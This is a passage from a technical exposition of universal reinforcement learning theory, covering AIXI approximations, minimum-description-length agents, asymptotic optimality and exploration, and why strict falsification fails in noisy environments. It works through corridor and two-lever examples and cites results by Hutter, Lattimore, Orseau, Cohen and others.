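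In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) took another approach with MC-AIXI-CTW, which they present as the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI. Its models are trees that predict the next bit of a percept from the most recent bits of the history. Each prediction follows the branches that match those bits, starting with the latest, until it reaches a leaf, which holds a probability for the next bit. The code for a tree's shape lists its nodes from the top, with 1 for each branching point and 0 for each leaf. Leaves at the maximum depth $D$ need no symbol, because no tree can branch there. The complexity of a tree $M$ is the length of its code, $\Gamma_D(M)$, and its prior weight is $2^{-\Gamma_D(M)}$. These weights sum to exactly 1.

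For example, one tree always looks at the last bit, and looks at the bit before it only if the last bit was 0. It has two branching points and three leaves. With $D = 3$ its code is 10100, so its weight is 1/32. With $D = 2$ the code shrinks to 101 and the weight rises to 1/8, although the tree makes the same predictions.

This prior measures how many different recent histories a model needs to distinguish, which can be very different from how hard the model's rule is to state. "Copy the bit from ten places back" is one line of code, but the corresponding tree must branch on all of the last ten bits, so it has 1,023 branching points and a code of at least 1,023 bits. If a rule depends on anything further back than $D$ bits, no tree in the class can express it in general. The probabilities in the leaves add nothing to the code length. Each leaf estimates its probability from counts, and the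 estimate is never exactly 0 or 1, so no observation can rule a tree out. A strict MDL agent with these models would therefore keep the smallest tree forever. Veness and colleagues avoid this by averaging over all the trees. The form of the prior lets them compute the average in time proportional to $D$ for each bit, while a direct calculation would take time on the order of $2^{2^D}$.

Time-bounded complexity addresses the reason that $K$ is not computable, which is that a program may run for any length of time before it halts. Leonid Levin's measure $Kt$ adds a charge for running time:

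$$Kt(x) = \min_{p}\,\{\,|p| + \log_2 t_p\,\}$$

where $p$ ranges over the programs that print $x$, $|p|$ is the length of $p$ in bits, and $t_p$ is the number of steps it takes. Each doubling of the running time costs one bit. This makes $Kt$ computable. A program that simply contains $x$ and prints it gives an upper limit $B$, and any better program must be shorter than $B$ bits and finish within $2^B$ steps, so a finite search finds the minimum. The search is still far too long for most purposes. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior applies a similar idea to beliefs, so that an explanation loses roughly half its weight when its computation takes twice as long.

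These measures can rank a long program that runs quickly ahead of a shorter one that runs slowly. A 100-bit program that takes $2^{20}$ steps scores 120. A 115-bit program that prints the same thing in 16 steps scores 119, so it determines $Kt$ even though it is longer. This ranking makes sense if fast processes are more likely to have produced the agent's world. If the true environment follows a short rule that takes a long time to compute, the agent will reach it late in the order.

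### An ordering is a prior belief

No order of the models is good in itself. Suppose the dispenser in the corridor always gives a reward and is equally likely to be on any of the five tiles. The true model is then equally likely to be in each of the five places in any order, so it has 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 false models ahead of it with equal probability, an average of two. The agent has to refute all the models ahead of the true one before it can act on it, and neither Kolmogorov complexity nor any surrogate can reduce that average.

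An order works better if the true model tends to come early, because fewer false models come before it. Suppose the probabilities for tiles 1 to 5 are 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Then an average of 1.1 false models come before the true one in numerical order, and 2.9 in reverse order. Ordering the models from most to least probable makes this average as low as possible. Anyone who expects an order to reduce the number of refutations therefore has a belief about which models are more probable, even if their stated reason for the order is simplicity.

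The agent's value depends on how far it walks as well as on how many models it refutes. With five equally likely tiles and $\gamma = 0.9$, numerical order gives an average value of 0.82. Moving $\nu_5$ to the front lowers it to 0.78, mainly because of the long walk back if the dispenser is on tile 1. Numerical order does better because nearby tiles take fewer steps to check, although they are no more likely to hold the dispenser. This advantage comes from the layout of the corridor, not the complexity of the models.

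In an infinite list, the models cannot all be equally probable, because their probabilities must sum to 1. The chance that the true model lies beyond position $n$ must shrink towards 0 as $n$ grows. If the model at position $i$ has a weight proportional to Hutter's $1/i^2$, the true model is among the first ten with probability 0.94. This does not prove that simple models deserve priority, because the same arithmetic applies to any list, including one that begins with a thousand absurdly complicated models. It also does not guarantee a short search, because the average position of the true model under these weights is infinite. Very late positions, though improbable, dominate the average.

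## Worlds without noise: what elimination learns and what it misses

In a deterministic world, a wrong prediction refutes the model that made it. An agent that follows the first consistent model therefore learns from every mistake and can make only a limited number of them. Hutter derives this limit for a learner that predicts but does not act. An agent that acts can stay within this limit and still do badly forever, because it may never make the observation that would refute its model.

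### Counting a predictor's errors

The learner sees a sequence one symbol at a time. Each model on its list specifies the whole sequence, and the true model is $\nu_m$, the $m$-th on the list. Like Gold's learner, this one always uses the first model consistent with the symbols seen so far, and it predicts the symbol that model gives next.

This learner makes at most $m-1$ errors. Each error refutes the model in use, and the learner permanently discards that model. The true model never errs, so the learner never discards it. Only the $m-1$ models ahead of it can cause errors, at most one each.

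Some lists reach this limit. Suppose $\nu_i$ consists of $i$ ones followed by zeros forever, and the true model is $\nu_{1024}$. After one 1, the learner follows $\nu_1$ and wrongly predicts a 0. After two ones, it follows $\nu_2$ and makes the same mistake. It makes one error for each of the 1,023 models listed before the true one.

Planning requires forecasts of more than one step. If the learner forecasts the next $h$ symbols at every step, and a forecast counts as wrong when any of its symbols is wrong, the limit on wrong forecasts rises to $h(m-1)$. This is because a model's first wrong symbol can appear in $h$ forecasts before the learner observes the actual symbol and rules the model out. For an agent with a fixed policy and $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards more than 44 steps away change the value by less than 0.01, so the first consistent model's estimate of that policy's value is off by more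 than 0.01 on at most $44(m-1)$ steps.

If the learner forecasts the entire future, the number of wrong forecasts is still finite, because every model listed before the true one either eventually gives a wrong symbol or always matches the truth. But $m$ no longer limits that number. For example, if the first of two models is an endless run of ones and the second, true model is $n$ ones followed by zeros, every forecast made before the first 0 arrives is wrong. This gives $n+1$ wrong forecasts, and $n$ can be arbitrarily large even though $m$ is only 2.

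A Bayesian predictor has a much better worst case. In Hutter's deterministic version, it adds up the weights of the consistent models behind each possible next symbol and predicts the symbol with the most weight. When it is wrong, the models behind the correct symbol held at most half of the remaining weight, so the error eliminates at least half. After $E$ errors, at most $2^{-E}$ of the original weight remains. The true model's weight is always part of the remainder, so

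$$w(\nu_m) \le 2^{-E}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad E \le \log_2\frac{1}{w(\nu_m)}.$$

With weights proportional to $1/i^2$, this limit is about $2\log_2 m$. For $m = 1024$ it allows 20 errors, compared with 1,023 for elimination.

On an infinite list of runs of ones, the Bayesian predictor with these weights makes only two errors. After the first 1, $\nu_1$ outweighs all the other models together, so the predictor wrongly expects a 0. From then on, the models with longer runs always outweigh the single model that predicts a 0 next, so the predictor keeps expecting ones and makes its second error when the first 0 arrives. But it has to run every model at every step, whereas elimination can run one model and test the next only when that one fails.

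Hutter also proves error bounds for stochastic models, but they apply to the penalised rule and not to strict elimination.

### Two levers

Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers at each step. Lever A always gives a reward of 1/2 and lever B always gives a reward of 1. The agent has two models. In the simpler one, $\nu_1$, lever A gives 1/2 and lever B gives 0. The other, $\nu_2$, is correct.

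The strict MDL agent starts with $\nu_1$, pulls A and receives 1/2, as $\nu_1$ predicted. It therefore keeps $\nu_1$ and pulls A again. It never pulls B, so nothing refutes $\nu_1$, and the agent earns 1/2 per step forever when it could earn 1.

This agent predicts every percept correctly, although Hutter's limit would allow it one error. The limit covers only what the agent observes, so it does not apply to the agent's mistake about a lever that it never pulls.

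It matters in which direction the model is wrong. Suppose the agent settles on a model $\nu$ and keeps it forever. All of $\nu$'s predictions along the agent's path then come true, so the agent earns exactly the value $V^*_\nu$ that it planned for, and its shortfall is

$$V^*_\mu - V^*_\nu.$$

When a model overestimates what the agent can earn, the agent follows the model's plan, receives less than predicted, and rules the model out. A model that underestimates it may never be ruled out. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* uses the same division to explain why Thompson sampling works. Thompson sampling draws its models at random, so it would eventually draw $\nu_2$ and pull lever B. In the corridor, every false model overestimated what staying on some tile would earn, so the strict agent could not get stuck on a false model.

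Choosing models by optimism removes the problem in finite classes. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, study an agent that follows the consistent model with the highest optimal value and switches only when an observation contradicts it. With the two levers, this agent starts with $\nu_2$ and pulls B. If $\nu_1$ were true, the agent would receive nothing, drop $\nu_2$ and switch to A after losing one step.

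Sunehag and Hutter prove that this agent eventually acts optimally in any finite class of deterministic environments. Once no more models are ruled out, the agent earns what its current model predicts. No consistent model has a higher optimal value, and the true environment is always consistent, so the agent earns at least the true optimum. They also limit the number of bad steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent is more than 0.01 short of the optimum on at most 44 steps for each model in the class.

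The limit depends on the size of the class, so it is useless when the class is infinite. In the class of all computable environments, an optimistic agent has no basis for choosing between actions, because whatever it does next, some environment consistent with its observations gives the full reward forever afterwards.

### Exploring in bursts

The bursts of random actions that Lattimore and Hutter use also work in an infinite class, that of all deterministic computable environments. They measure success by the shortfall $V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})$, which compares the agent's policy with the best possible continuation from the same history. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the shortfall to go to zero in every environment in the class. Weak asymptotic optimality requires this only of its average over time:

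$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})\big] = 0.$$

A weakly optimal agent can make bad mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of time it spends on them tends to zero. In the two-lever example, the strict agent satisfies neither definition of optimality, because its shortfall is always 1/2.

At step $n$, Lattimore and Hutter's policy has a $1/n$ chance of starting a burst of about $\log n$ random actions. Between bursts, it follows the first consistent model. In the first million steps, it starts about 14 bursts on average and takes roughly 150 random actions, if the logarithm is base 2. The bursts become rarer but never stop, because the sum of $1/n$ is infinite.

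The bursts of random exploration also have to become longer. Suppose that lever B gives no reward until the agent has pulled it ten times in a row. The agent then learns nothing from an isolated random pull of B, but if it chooses levers by coin flip for ten pulls, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of choosing B every time. Another environment might require twenty pulls, or a thousand, so no fixed length is enough for the whole class.

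Their Theorem 11 states that this policy is weakly asymptotically optimal with probability 1 under the geometric discounting used here. The proof has four steps.

1. **The model settles.** As with the strict agent, the position of the first consistent model never falls and never passes that of the true environment. A sequence of whole numbers that never falls and has an upper limit must stop changing. From some step on, the agent therefore uses one model $\nu$ forever, and nothing refutes it, not even the random bursts.

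2. **Bursts begin at costly steps.** Suppose $\nu$'s optimal policy is costly, meaning that its average shortfall in the true environment does not go to zero. Then for some $\delta > 0$, its shortfall is at least $\delta$ on a substantial fraction of steps, again and again. These costly steps are common enough that the burst probabilities $1/n$, added up over them alone, have an infinite sum. With probability 1, infinitely many bursts begin at costly steps.

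3. **One of these bursts refutes the model.** Choose $h$ so that everything more than $h$ steps away is worth less than $\delta/2$. At a costly step, $\nu$ must give a wrong percept within $h$ steps, either along its own plan or along the truly best plan. If it were right about both, its own plan would be less than $\delta$ short. (Lattimore and Hutter mention only the best plan, but the argument works for either.) With two actions, $h$ coin flips match any given plan with probability $2^{-h}$. This probability is the same for every burst that is long enough, so with infinitely many bursts, one of them eventually matches and refutes $\nu$. But nothing refutes $\nu$, so it cannot be costly.

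4. **The bursts themselves cost little.** The share of steps that lie in a burst or shortly before one goes to zero. The agent's average value is therefore the same in the limit as that of $\nu$'s optimal policy.

The proof does not show that $\nu$ is the true environment. For example, $\nu$ may be wrong about what the other lever would have paid on the very first step. The agent can never check this, and the mistake does it no harm.

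The theorem also gives no indication of how long learning takes. With $\delta = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, $h$ is 44. If only one sequence of 44 actions exposes the false model, a burst has about a one in 18 trillion chance of finding it. The expected number of bursts grows only as the logarithm of time, so that number reaches 18 trillion only after a number of steps with more than seven trillion digits.

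The proof doesn't rely on simplicity. It needs only a finite position for every environment, so the list can be in any order. The order can greatly affect how much reward the strict agent, which has no bursts, earns. If $\nu_2$ comes first in the lever example, the agent pulls B from the start and earns 1 at every step.

### Three limits

Lattimore and Hutter's Theorem 8 shows why they settle for weak optimality and for a policy that no algorithm can carry out. Its three parts all concern the class of deterministic computable environments. In each proof, they take an arbitrary policy, let it act in one environment, and build a second environment that looks the same to the policy but where it does badly.

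**No policy is strongly asymptotically optimal** for any computable discount function. With geometric discounting, the proof is short. Suppose lever A gives reward 1/2 and lever B gives 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, pulling B once lowers the value from 0.5 to at most 0.45, so a strongly optimal policy must stop pulling B after some step $T$. In a second environment, identical up to step $T$ but with B giving reward 1 afterwards, the policy receives the same percepts, so it keeps pulling A and its value stays 1/2 below the optimum forever. For other discount functions, a single pull of B may barely lower the value, so Lattimore and Hutter use an environment in which only a long run of pulls leads to the higher reward.

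**No computable policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal.** For any computable policy, consider an environment that gives reward 0 for the action the policy prescribes and reward 1 for any other action. This environment is computable because it only has to run the policy. The policy gets reward 0 at every step, although any other action would have given 1.

Lattimore and Hutter consider this less serious than it looks. The hostile environment is roughly as complex as the policy, and the world is not usually an adversary that runs a copy of the agent. It might become one if it contained other learning agents, which could lead to an arms race in complexity. The obstacle can disappear for smaller classes of environments. If a program can list the environments and each is computable, the burst policy needs only a source of random numbers. One such class consists of worlds with finitely many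 fully visible states, non-random transitions and rational rewards.

**For some discount functions, no policy is weakly asymptotically optimal.** In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the reward at step $k$ has weight $1/(k(k+1))$. The total weight from step $t$ onwards is $1/t$, so half of it lies from step $2t$ onwards. For an agent at step one million, the rewards from step two million onwards carry as much total weight as those from the million steps before.

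Such an agent has to explore for about as long as it has already been running. Suppose A pays 1/2 and B pays 1/4. If a policy pulls B from step $t$ to step $2t$, its average value over the first $2t$ steps falls at least 1/64 below the optimum of 1/2, so a weakly optimal policy can do this only finitely often. In another environment, such a run raises B's reward to 1 if it starts after some late step. By then the policy has stopped making such runs, so it never discovers the higher reward and stays at least 1/8 short of the optimum. Lattimore and Hutter expected the result to hold for other discount functions whose horizon grows in proportion to time, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* reports a general theorem that Lattimore proved in 2013.

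### How a randomised policy avoids the first limit

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, present Inq (short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner), an agent that seems to contradict the first part of Theorem 8. They prove that its shortfall goes to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment, including stochastic ones, if the agent does not become ever more farsighted. Geometric discounting meets this condition.

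The two results are compatible because they rest on different definitions of a policy. Lattimore and Hutter's policy is a function that gives exactly one action for each history. Inq's policy gives probabilities for actions, and its value is an average over both its own future random choices and what the environment does.

Suppose lever A pays 1/2 and lever B pays nothing, and an agent pulls B with probability $1/t$ at step $t$. Its expected loss per step is at most $1/(2t)$ from then on, so its shortfall goes to zero. But the probabilities sum to infinity, so with probability 1 the agent pulls B infinitely often. The proof of the first limit fails because there is no step $T$ after which the agent never pulls B. If the agent instead drew all its random numbers in advance and wrote them into its policy, the policy would be deterministic. Each scheduled pull of B would then lower the policy's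 value by a definite amount, and the proof would apply again.

Lattimore and Hutter's burst policy also uses random numbers, and they call it "essentially a stochastic policy". It is still not strongly optimal, because it commits to each burst. In the lever example, an agent starting a long burst of coin flips can expect a reward of only about 1/4 per step until the burst ends. Such bursts start infinitely often, so the agent's shortfall does not go to zero. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a similar example for Thompson sampling, which keeps each randomly drawn model for a whole planning horizon.

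Inq avoids such commitments. At each step, it considers "expeditions" of every length, which are plans chosen to yield as much information as possible about which environment is true. It follows an expedition one step at a time, with a probability proportional to the expected information, up to a maximum that is lower for longer expeditions. To complete a ten-step expedition, it must randomly choose to continue ten times. Its prior leaves only a finite amount of information to gain, so the probability of exploring goes to zero. By then the agent can predict the results of every plan of a given length accurately enough to choose well.

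A fixed schedule such as $1/t$ would not be enough in general because, as *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) points out, it can miss events that become rarer and rarer. Suppose lever B gives a reward of 1 only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. An agent that tries B with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ has about a 29% chance of never trying it at any of those steps, and would then fall short at every one of them. These steps are so rare that the average shortfall still goes to zero, so this example is a problem only for strong optimality.

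The other two limits are harder to avoid. Inq is not computable, and Cohen and colleagues note that a small change to Lattimore and Hutter's argument shows that no computable policy can be strongly optimal, even a randomised one. The environment could, for instance, reward whichever action the policy is less likely to take. They also suspect, but do not prove, that no agent with an ever-growing horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments.

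### Why Bayesian agents stop exploring

A Bayes-optimal agent explores only if it expects the value of the information to outweigh the reward it expects to lose. In the two-lever example, suppose the agent gives the true model $\nu_2$ a weight of $w$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. Pulling A forever is worth 0.5. Pulling B once and then choosing the better lever is worth $w + 0.45(1-w)$, which is more than 0.5 only if $w$ is more than 1/11. Below that, the agent pulls A, learns nothing about B and never changes its mind. A more patient agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ tries B whenever $w$ is above about 0.01. The strict agent would never try B even if $\nu_2$ had a weight of 0.99, as long as $\nu_1$ came first.

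Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. In 2010, Orseau's *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* showed that it is not. The result holds for every fixed prior, so choosing a better universal machine cannot solve the problem.

The proof in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* uses an environment where one action always gives a reward of 1/2 and the other starts a long series of steps without reward. The series is longer the later the agent enters it, so entering it late is worth almost nothing. If the agent kept entering it, its mixture would learn to predict this low value accurately. But the true environment is deterministic and all its predictions come true, so its weight never falls below its prior $w(\mu)$. Since the agent can always get 1/2 there by exploiting, the optimal value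 under the mixture is at least $w(\mu)/2$. The predicted value of exploring would eventually fall below this bound, so the agent must stop exploring at some step. Another environment behaves identically up to that step and then gives a reward of 1 for exploring. The agent never discovers this reward there, so its value stays 1/2 below the optimum.

Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". Cohen and colleagues (2020) illustrate it with a smaller class of environments. A safe action always gives a reward of 1/2, while a risky one gives nothing until some unknown step and a reward of 1 after that. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to that step never coming and spreads the rest over all the steps at which it might. Trying the risky action at the start has an expected value of at least 0.5875, so the agent explores. But if an attempt fails at step 100, the probability that the reward will never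 come rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.46, compared with 0.5 for the safe action, so the agent never tries again, even if the risky action starts to give rewards at step 1,000. The same calculation shows that the agent stops exploring after any failed attempt from step 9 onwards.

*From AGI to ASI* explains that AIXI maximises expected reward averaged over all computable environments under its prior, so it has not miscalculated when it misses the highest reward in some of them. An agent that explores forever gives up some of that average to do well eventually in environments that AIXI considers too improbable to check.

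### What exploration can cost

Both kinds of asymptotic optimality ignore irreversible mistakes. They compare the agent with the best policy from where it is now, so an agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal because no policy could do better from there. Lattimore and Hutter see this as unavoidable when an agent has to learn in worlds where it cannot always recover.

Cohen and colleagues prove in the 2020 paper that any agent with this guarantee also faces the danger. They assume that the true environment never lets the agent approach the maximum reward forever. If the agent is strongly optimal in all computable environments, then any given event that might happen to it, such as its own destruction, will with probability 1 either happen or eventually become inaccessible to it. An agent that can no longer do anything that might destroy it has lost so much power to act that they call it "incapacitated".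 A slightly weaker version of the result holds for weakly optimal agents.

Suppose an agent tries some plan only a finite number of times in a situation that keeps recurring. In some computable environment, everything looks the same up to that point, but one more attempt would earn the full reward forever. An agent that must be optimal in every environment therefore has to try again. The argument applies to every computable plan, including those that carry a fixed chance of destroying the agent each time. If the agent repeats such plans often enough, one of them destroys it. Cohen and colleagues therefore regard AIXI's decision to stop exploring as reasonable. They propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, and prove that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor.

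This theorem does not cover the strict MDL agent, because that agent does not explore, but the agent is not safe either. If the simplest consistent model wrongly places a large reward inside a trap, the agent goes there at once. It finds no reward and rules out the model, but by then it is too late to use what it has learned.

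## Why noise prevents strict falsification

In a deterministic world, a missing reward refutes the model that predicted it. Under noise, a model that assigns even a small probability to the reward not arriving is not ruled out, so the strict MDL agent keeps acting on that model.

### The argument from positive probability

The argument has three premises:

1. The agent drops the model in use, $\rho$, only when $\rho(e_{1:t}\parallel a_{1:t}) = 0$.
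2. That probability is a product of $t$ factors, one for each percept, and a product of finitely many positive numbers is positive.
3. The model $\rho$ gives positive probability to every percept that the agent can meet while it follows $\rho$'s optimal policy.

The agent therefore follows $\rho$ forever. The first premise restates the agent's rule and the second is arithmetic, so only the third depends on the models and the world. In a deterministic class, the third premise fails as soon as $\rho$ makes a mistake on the agent's path. Under noise, it often holds however bad $\rho$'s predictions are. Aslanides gives the example of an agent that watches a slightly noisy video feed. If noise can give any pixel any value, then every model of the feed assigns every image a nonzero probability, and no image can rule out any of the models.

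Some models satisfy the third premise in every possible world, because they give positive probability to every percept after every history and action. The agent can never get past the first such model in its list. This is a serious problem if the list contains all computable stochastic environments in order of complexity, because one very simple environment produces every percept uniformly at random, whatever the agent does. If there are 16 possible percepts, each has probability 1/16 at every step. No experience refutes this model, and every action is equally good under it, so an agent that reaches it will choose every later action by its tie-breaking rule. Ordering by simplicity makes the problem worse, because a model in which anything may happen takes very few bits to specify and so comes early in the list. Gold's learner had the same problem with the unlimited language at the top of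 its list.

### When an unrefuted model does harm

A false model that survives forever need not cost the agent anything. It does so if three conditions hold:

- The model $\rho$ comes before the true environment $\mu$ in the order, and experience refutes every model ahead of $\rho$, so the agent reaches it.
- The model allows every history that $\mu$ can produce while the agent follows $\rho$'s policy. In symbols, $\mu(e_{1:t}\parallel a_{1:t}) > 0$ implies $\rho(e_{1:t}\parallel a_{1:t}) > 0$ for all such histories.
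- That policy is poor in the true environment: $V_\mu^{\pi^*_\rho} < V_\mu^*$ when the agent adopts $\rho$. For the harm to last, this gap must also not shrink to zero later.

Without the first condition, the agent never uses $\rho$. If $\rho$ excludes some of the histories in the second condition, the agent discards $\rho$ when one of them occurs, so whether it gets stuck may depend on chance. The third condition excludes harmless mistakes. For example, a model that puts the dispenser on the correct tile but has $\theta = 0.5$ instead of 0.75 is wrong about the probability of every reward there, yet its optimal policy is also optimal in the true environment.

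The false model of the two levers meets all three conditions without any noise, because the agent never saw the evidence against it. With noise, the model can also be wrong about the results of actions the agent actually takes. The agent can then earn much less than it planned for and have plenty of evidence against the model, but its rule doesn't use that evidence.

### The corridor with an unreliable dispenser

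Suppose the dispenser is on tile 4 and gives a reward with probability $\theta = 0.75$, while the other tiles never give one. The agent knows all this except the dispenser's position, and tries the models in numerical order. It begins with $\nu_1$, stays on tile 1 and receives nothing. Under $\nu_1$, a step on tile 1 goes unrewarded with probability 0.25, so after $t$ unrewarded steps the model's likelihood, the probability it assigns to the percepts so far, is $4^{-t}$.

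The table also shows the weight of $\nu_1$ if all five models start with weight 1/5.

| Unpaid steps on tile 1 | Likelihood of $\nu_1$ | Weight of $\nu_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.00098 | 0.00024 |
| 10 | about $10^{-6}$ | about $2\times10^{-7}$ |
| 100 | about $6\times10^{-61}$ | about $2\times10^{-61}$ |

The other four models give each of these unrewarded steps probability 1, so every step adds 2 bits of evidence against $\nu_1$. But the probability $\nu_1$ gives to $t$ such steps, $4^{-t}$, is always positive, so $\nu_1$ is never ruled out, and the agent stays on tile 1 forever and gets no reward. The best policy has a value of $\gamma^2\theta \approx 0.61$ at the start, with $\gamma = 0.9$.

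The same thing happened in Aslanides's gridworld simulation, where the agent never left its first tile. Aslanides notes that it would eventually have left in a longer run, because computers round extremely small numbers to zero. The smallest positive number in standard 64-bit arithmetic is $2^{-1074}$. In the corridor, the weight of $\nu_1$ would fall below that after about 540 steps, and the program would then treat the model as refuted. The agent would spend about as long on each of tiles 2 and 3, and reach the dispenser after roughly 1,600 steps. It escapes only because of the rounding, so it would stay on tile 1 if the program stored the logarithms of the weights, as programmers often do to avoid this rounding.

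A single reward on tile 4 would rule out every model except $\nu_4$, since all the others give it probability 0. The agent never receives that reward because $\nu_1$'s policy never leads it there. Occasional bursts of random actions, like those in Lattimore and Hutter's policy, would solve the problem in this corridor, because a burst would eventually take the agent to tile 4 on a step when the dispenser gives a reward.

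Putting the models in a different order can also help, but only with luck. If $\nu_5$ comes first, the agent heads for tile 5 and crosses tile 4, where the dispenser is, on the way. With probability 0.75 the dispenser gives a reward, which refutes all the false models at once, and the agent stays. With probability 0.25 it gives none, and the agent continues to tile 5 and stays there forever without a reward. When the dispenser was fully reliable, this order always led the agent to it.

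### When every tile sometimes pays

Now suppose that the tiles without the dispenser also give a reward, with probability 0.05, and that all five models include these false rewards. Every model then assigns positive probability to both reward and no reward on every tile. No observation can rule out any model, whatever the agent does, so the agent keeps whichever model comes first.

In numerical order, that is again $\nu_1$. The agent stays on tile 1, where a payment has probability 0.05 in truth and 0.75 under $\nu_1$. An unpaid step is $0.95/0.25 = 3.8$ times as probable under the true model, which is about 1.93 bits of evidence against $\nu_1$. A payment is 15 times as probable under $\nu_1$, or about 3.91 bits in its favour. The average over what really happens is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how fast observations from one distribution reveal that another is wrong:

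$$0.05\log_2\frac{0.05}{0.75} + 0.95\log_2\frac{0.95}{0.25} \approx -0.20 + 1.83 = 1.63 \text{ bits per step}.$$

Individual payments favour the false model, but they are too rare to outweigh the rest of the evidence. Hutter uses the law of large numbers to show that, for independent observations like these, the average evidence per step converges to the divergence. The total therefore grows without limit, and after 100 steps it is about 163 bits, give or take 13, or odds of roughly $10^{49}$ to 1 in favour of the true model.

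None of this changes the agent's behaviour. It earns 0.05 per step on average, while the best policy from the start has a value of about 0.62. Making the false payments rarer wouldn't help, because even if they happened once in a billion steps, no percept could refute a model.

Exploration no longer helps. A random burst may carry the agent to tile 4, where it may stay for twenty steps and receive fifteen rewards. When the burst ends, $\nu_1$ is still consistent, and the agent walks back to tile 1. Lattimore and Hutter's optimality proof fails here because it relies on a burst eventually producing a percept inconsistent with the false model.

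Choosing the model with the highest optimal value doesn't help either. From tile 1, $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ share the highest value, because the agent can reach either dispenser on its first step. If ties go to the model listed first, the optimistic agent picks $\nu_1$ and gets stuck on it too. Sunehag and Hutter point out that a stochastic model may never become completely inconsistent, even if its probabilities are far from the true ones. For stochastic classes, they replace strict falsification with a threshold.

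### Worlds where noise is harmless

Randomness in an environment does not by itself satisfy the third premise, so Aslanides's statement that the strict agent "will fail in stochastic environments" is too strong as a general claim.

Suppose the dispenser's tile is red, the other tiles are white, and the agent sees the colour of the tile it is on. Rewards are as noisy as before, but $\nu_1$ now gives probability 0 to a white tile 1, so the first percept refutes it. The agent then tries tiles 2 and 3 and reaches the dispenser on its fourth step, as it did when there was no noise. It can ignore the noise in the rewards because the colours alone distinguish the models.

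The separating percept can be random. Suppose all the tiles look alike, but a warning light comes on with probability 0.1 at each step that ends on a tile without the dispenser and never comes on at the dispenser. The agent waits on tile 1 until the light comes on, which refutes $\nu_1$, then does the same on tiles 2 and 3. This takes about 30 steps on average. In general, if every step has at least a fixed chance $p$ of producing a percept that the model in use excludes, the agent drops that model with probability 1, after an average of at most $1/p$ steps.

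Whether a percept can refute a model depends on which percepts the model excludes, and this can have little to do with how noisy they are. Suppose one model puts the temperature of a room at 20 degrees and another at 25. If the thermometer is never wrong by more than one degree, a single reading of 20.3 refutes the second model. If the errors instead follow a bell curve, any reading is possible under both models, so no reading can refute either. This is true even if the typical error is only a hundredth of a degree, which would make this thermometer more accurate than the first. A reading of 20.3 would then be extremely improbable at 25 degrees, but still not impossible.

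Strict falsification is fragile. If someone building a model gives every percept a tiny extra probability as a precaution against surprises, the model's predictions barely change, but it becomes impossible to refute.

### Certain on an infinite sequence, open at every finite step

In the corridor with false payments, an infinite record of rewards from tile 1 would refute $\nu_1$. By the law of large numbers, the fraction of paid steps converges with probability 1 to 0.05 in the true environment and to 0.75 under $\nu_1$. The set of infinite sequences in which this fraction converges to 0.05 therefore has probability 1 in the true environment and probability 0 under $\nu_1$. Mathematicians call such distributions mutually singular.

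At any finite step, however, the agent has seen only the beginning of the sequence, and any beginning is compatible with either long-run fraction. A thousand unrewarded steps in a row could still be followed by an endless run in which three steps out of four give a reward. The weight of $\nu_1$ converges to 0, but the agent rules out an environment only if its current weight is exactly 0.

Other differences never become clear, even on an infinite sequence. Suppose a tile gives a reward with probability 1/2, while a model assigns this a probability of $1/2 + 1/(4t)$ at step $t$. The model is wrong at every step, but its errors shrink so quickly that an infinite sequence yields, on average, only about a third of a bit of evidence against it. This does little harm, because the model's predictions converge to the truth.

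Sunehag and Hutter prove that these are the only two possibilities. Let an agent follow any policy $\pi$ in the true environment $\mu$, and take any other model $\nu$. With probability 1,

$$\frac{\nu(e_{1:t}\parallel a_{1:t})}{\mu(e_{1:t}\parallel a_{1:t})} \to 0 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \big|V_\mu^\pi(h_{1:t}) - V_\nu^\pi(h_{1:t})\big| \to 0.$$

If a model keeps giving the wrong value for the agent's policy, the evidence against it grows without limit. The model $\nu_1$ in the corridor does this, so a rule that used likelihoods could detect its error. The false model of the two levers gives exactly the right value for the agent's own policy, so likelihoods would not reveal its mistake about the other lever.

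Chance may decide whether the data will separate two models. Hutter describes two models that agree about the whole future after one outcome of the first observation, but describe coins with different biases after the other. Nobody can tell in advance whether the data will separate such a pair.

No rule, however clever, can refute $\nu_1$ at a finite step without any risk of error. *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (Genin and Kelly, 2017) draws the distinction that explains why. Some information rules out possibilities by logic. For example, a single 1 refutes the hypothesis that a sequence consists entirely of zeros, so a method that rejects this hypothesis only when it sees a 1 will never reject it wrongly. But a random sample is often logically compatible with every distribution under consideration.

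For samples, Genin and Kelly therefore use a weaker standard. A hypothesis is statistically refutable if, for every $\alpha > 0$, some method rejects it with probability at most $\alpha$ at each sample size when it is true, and with probability tending to 1 as the sample grows when it is false. By this standard, the hypothesis that a coin's bias is exactly 0.5 is refutable but not verifiable in the corresponding sense, because the true bias might always differ from 0.5 by too little for the sample to show.

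Strict falsification requires $\alpha = 0$, meaning no chance of rejecting the true environment. In the corridor with false payments, every finite run of rewards has positive probability under $\nu_1$. A method that rejects $\nu_1$ after some run therefore has a positive chance of rejecting it when it is true. Any rule with no chance of this error can never reject $\nu_1$, so it has the same problem as the strict agent.

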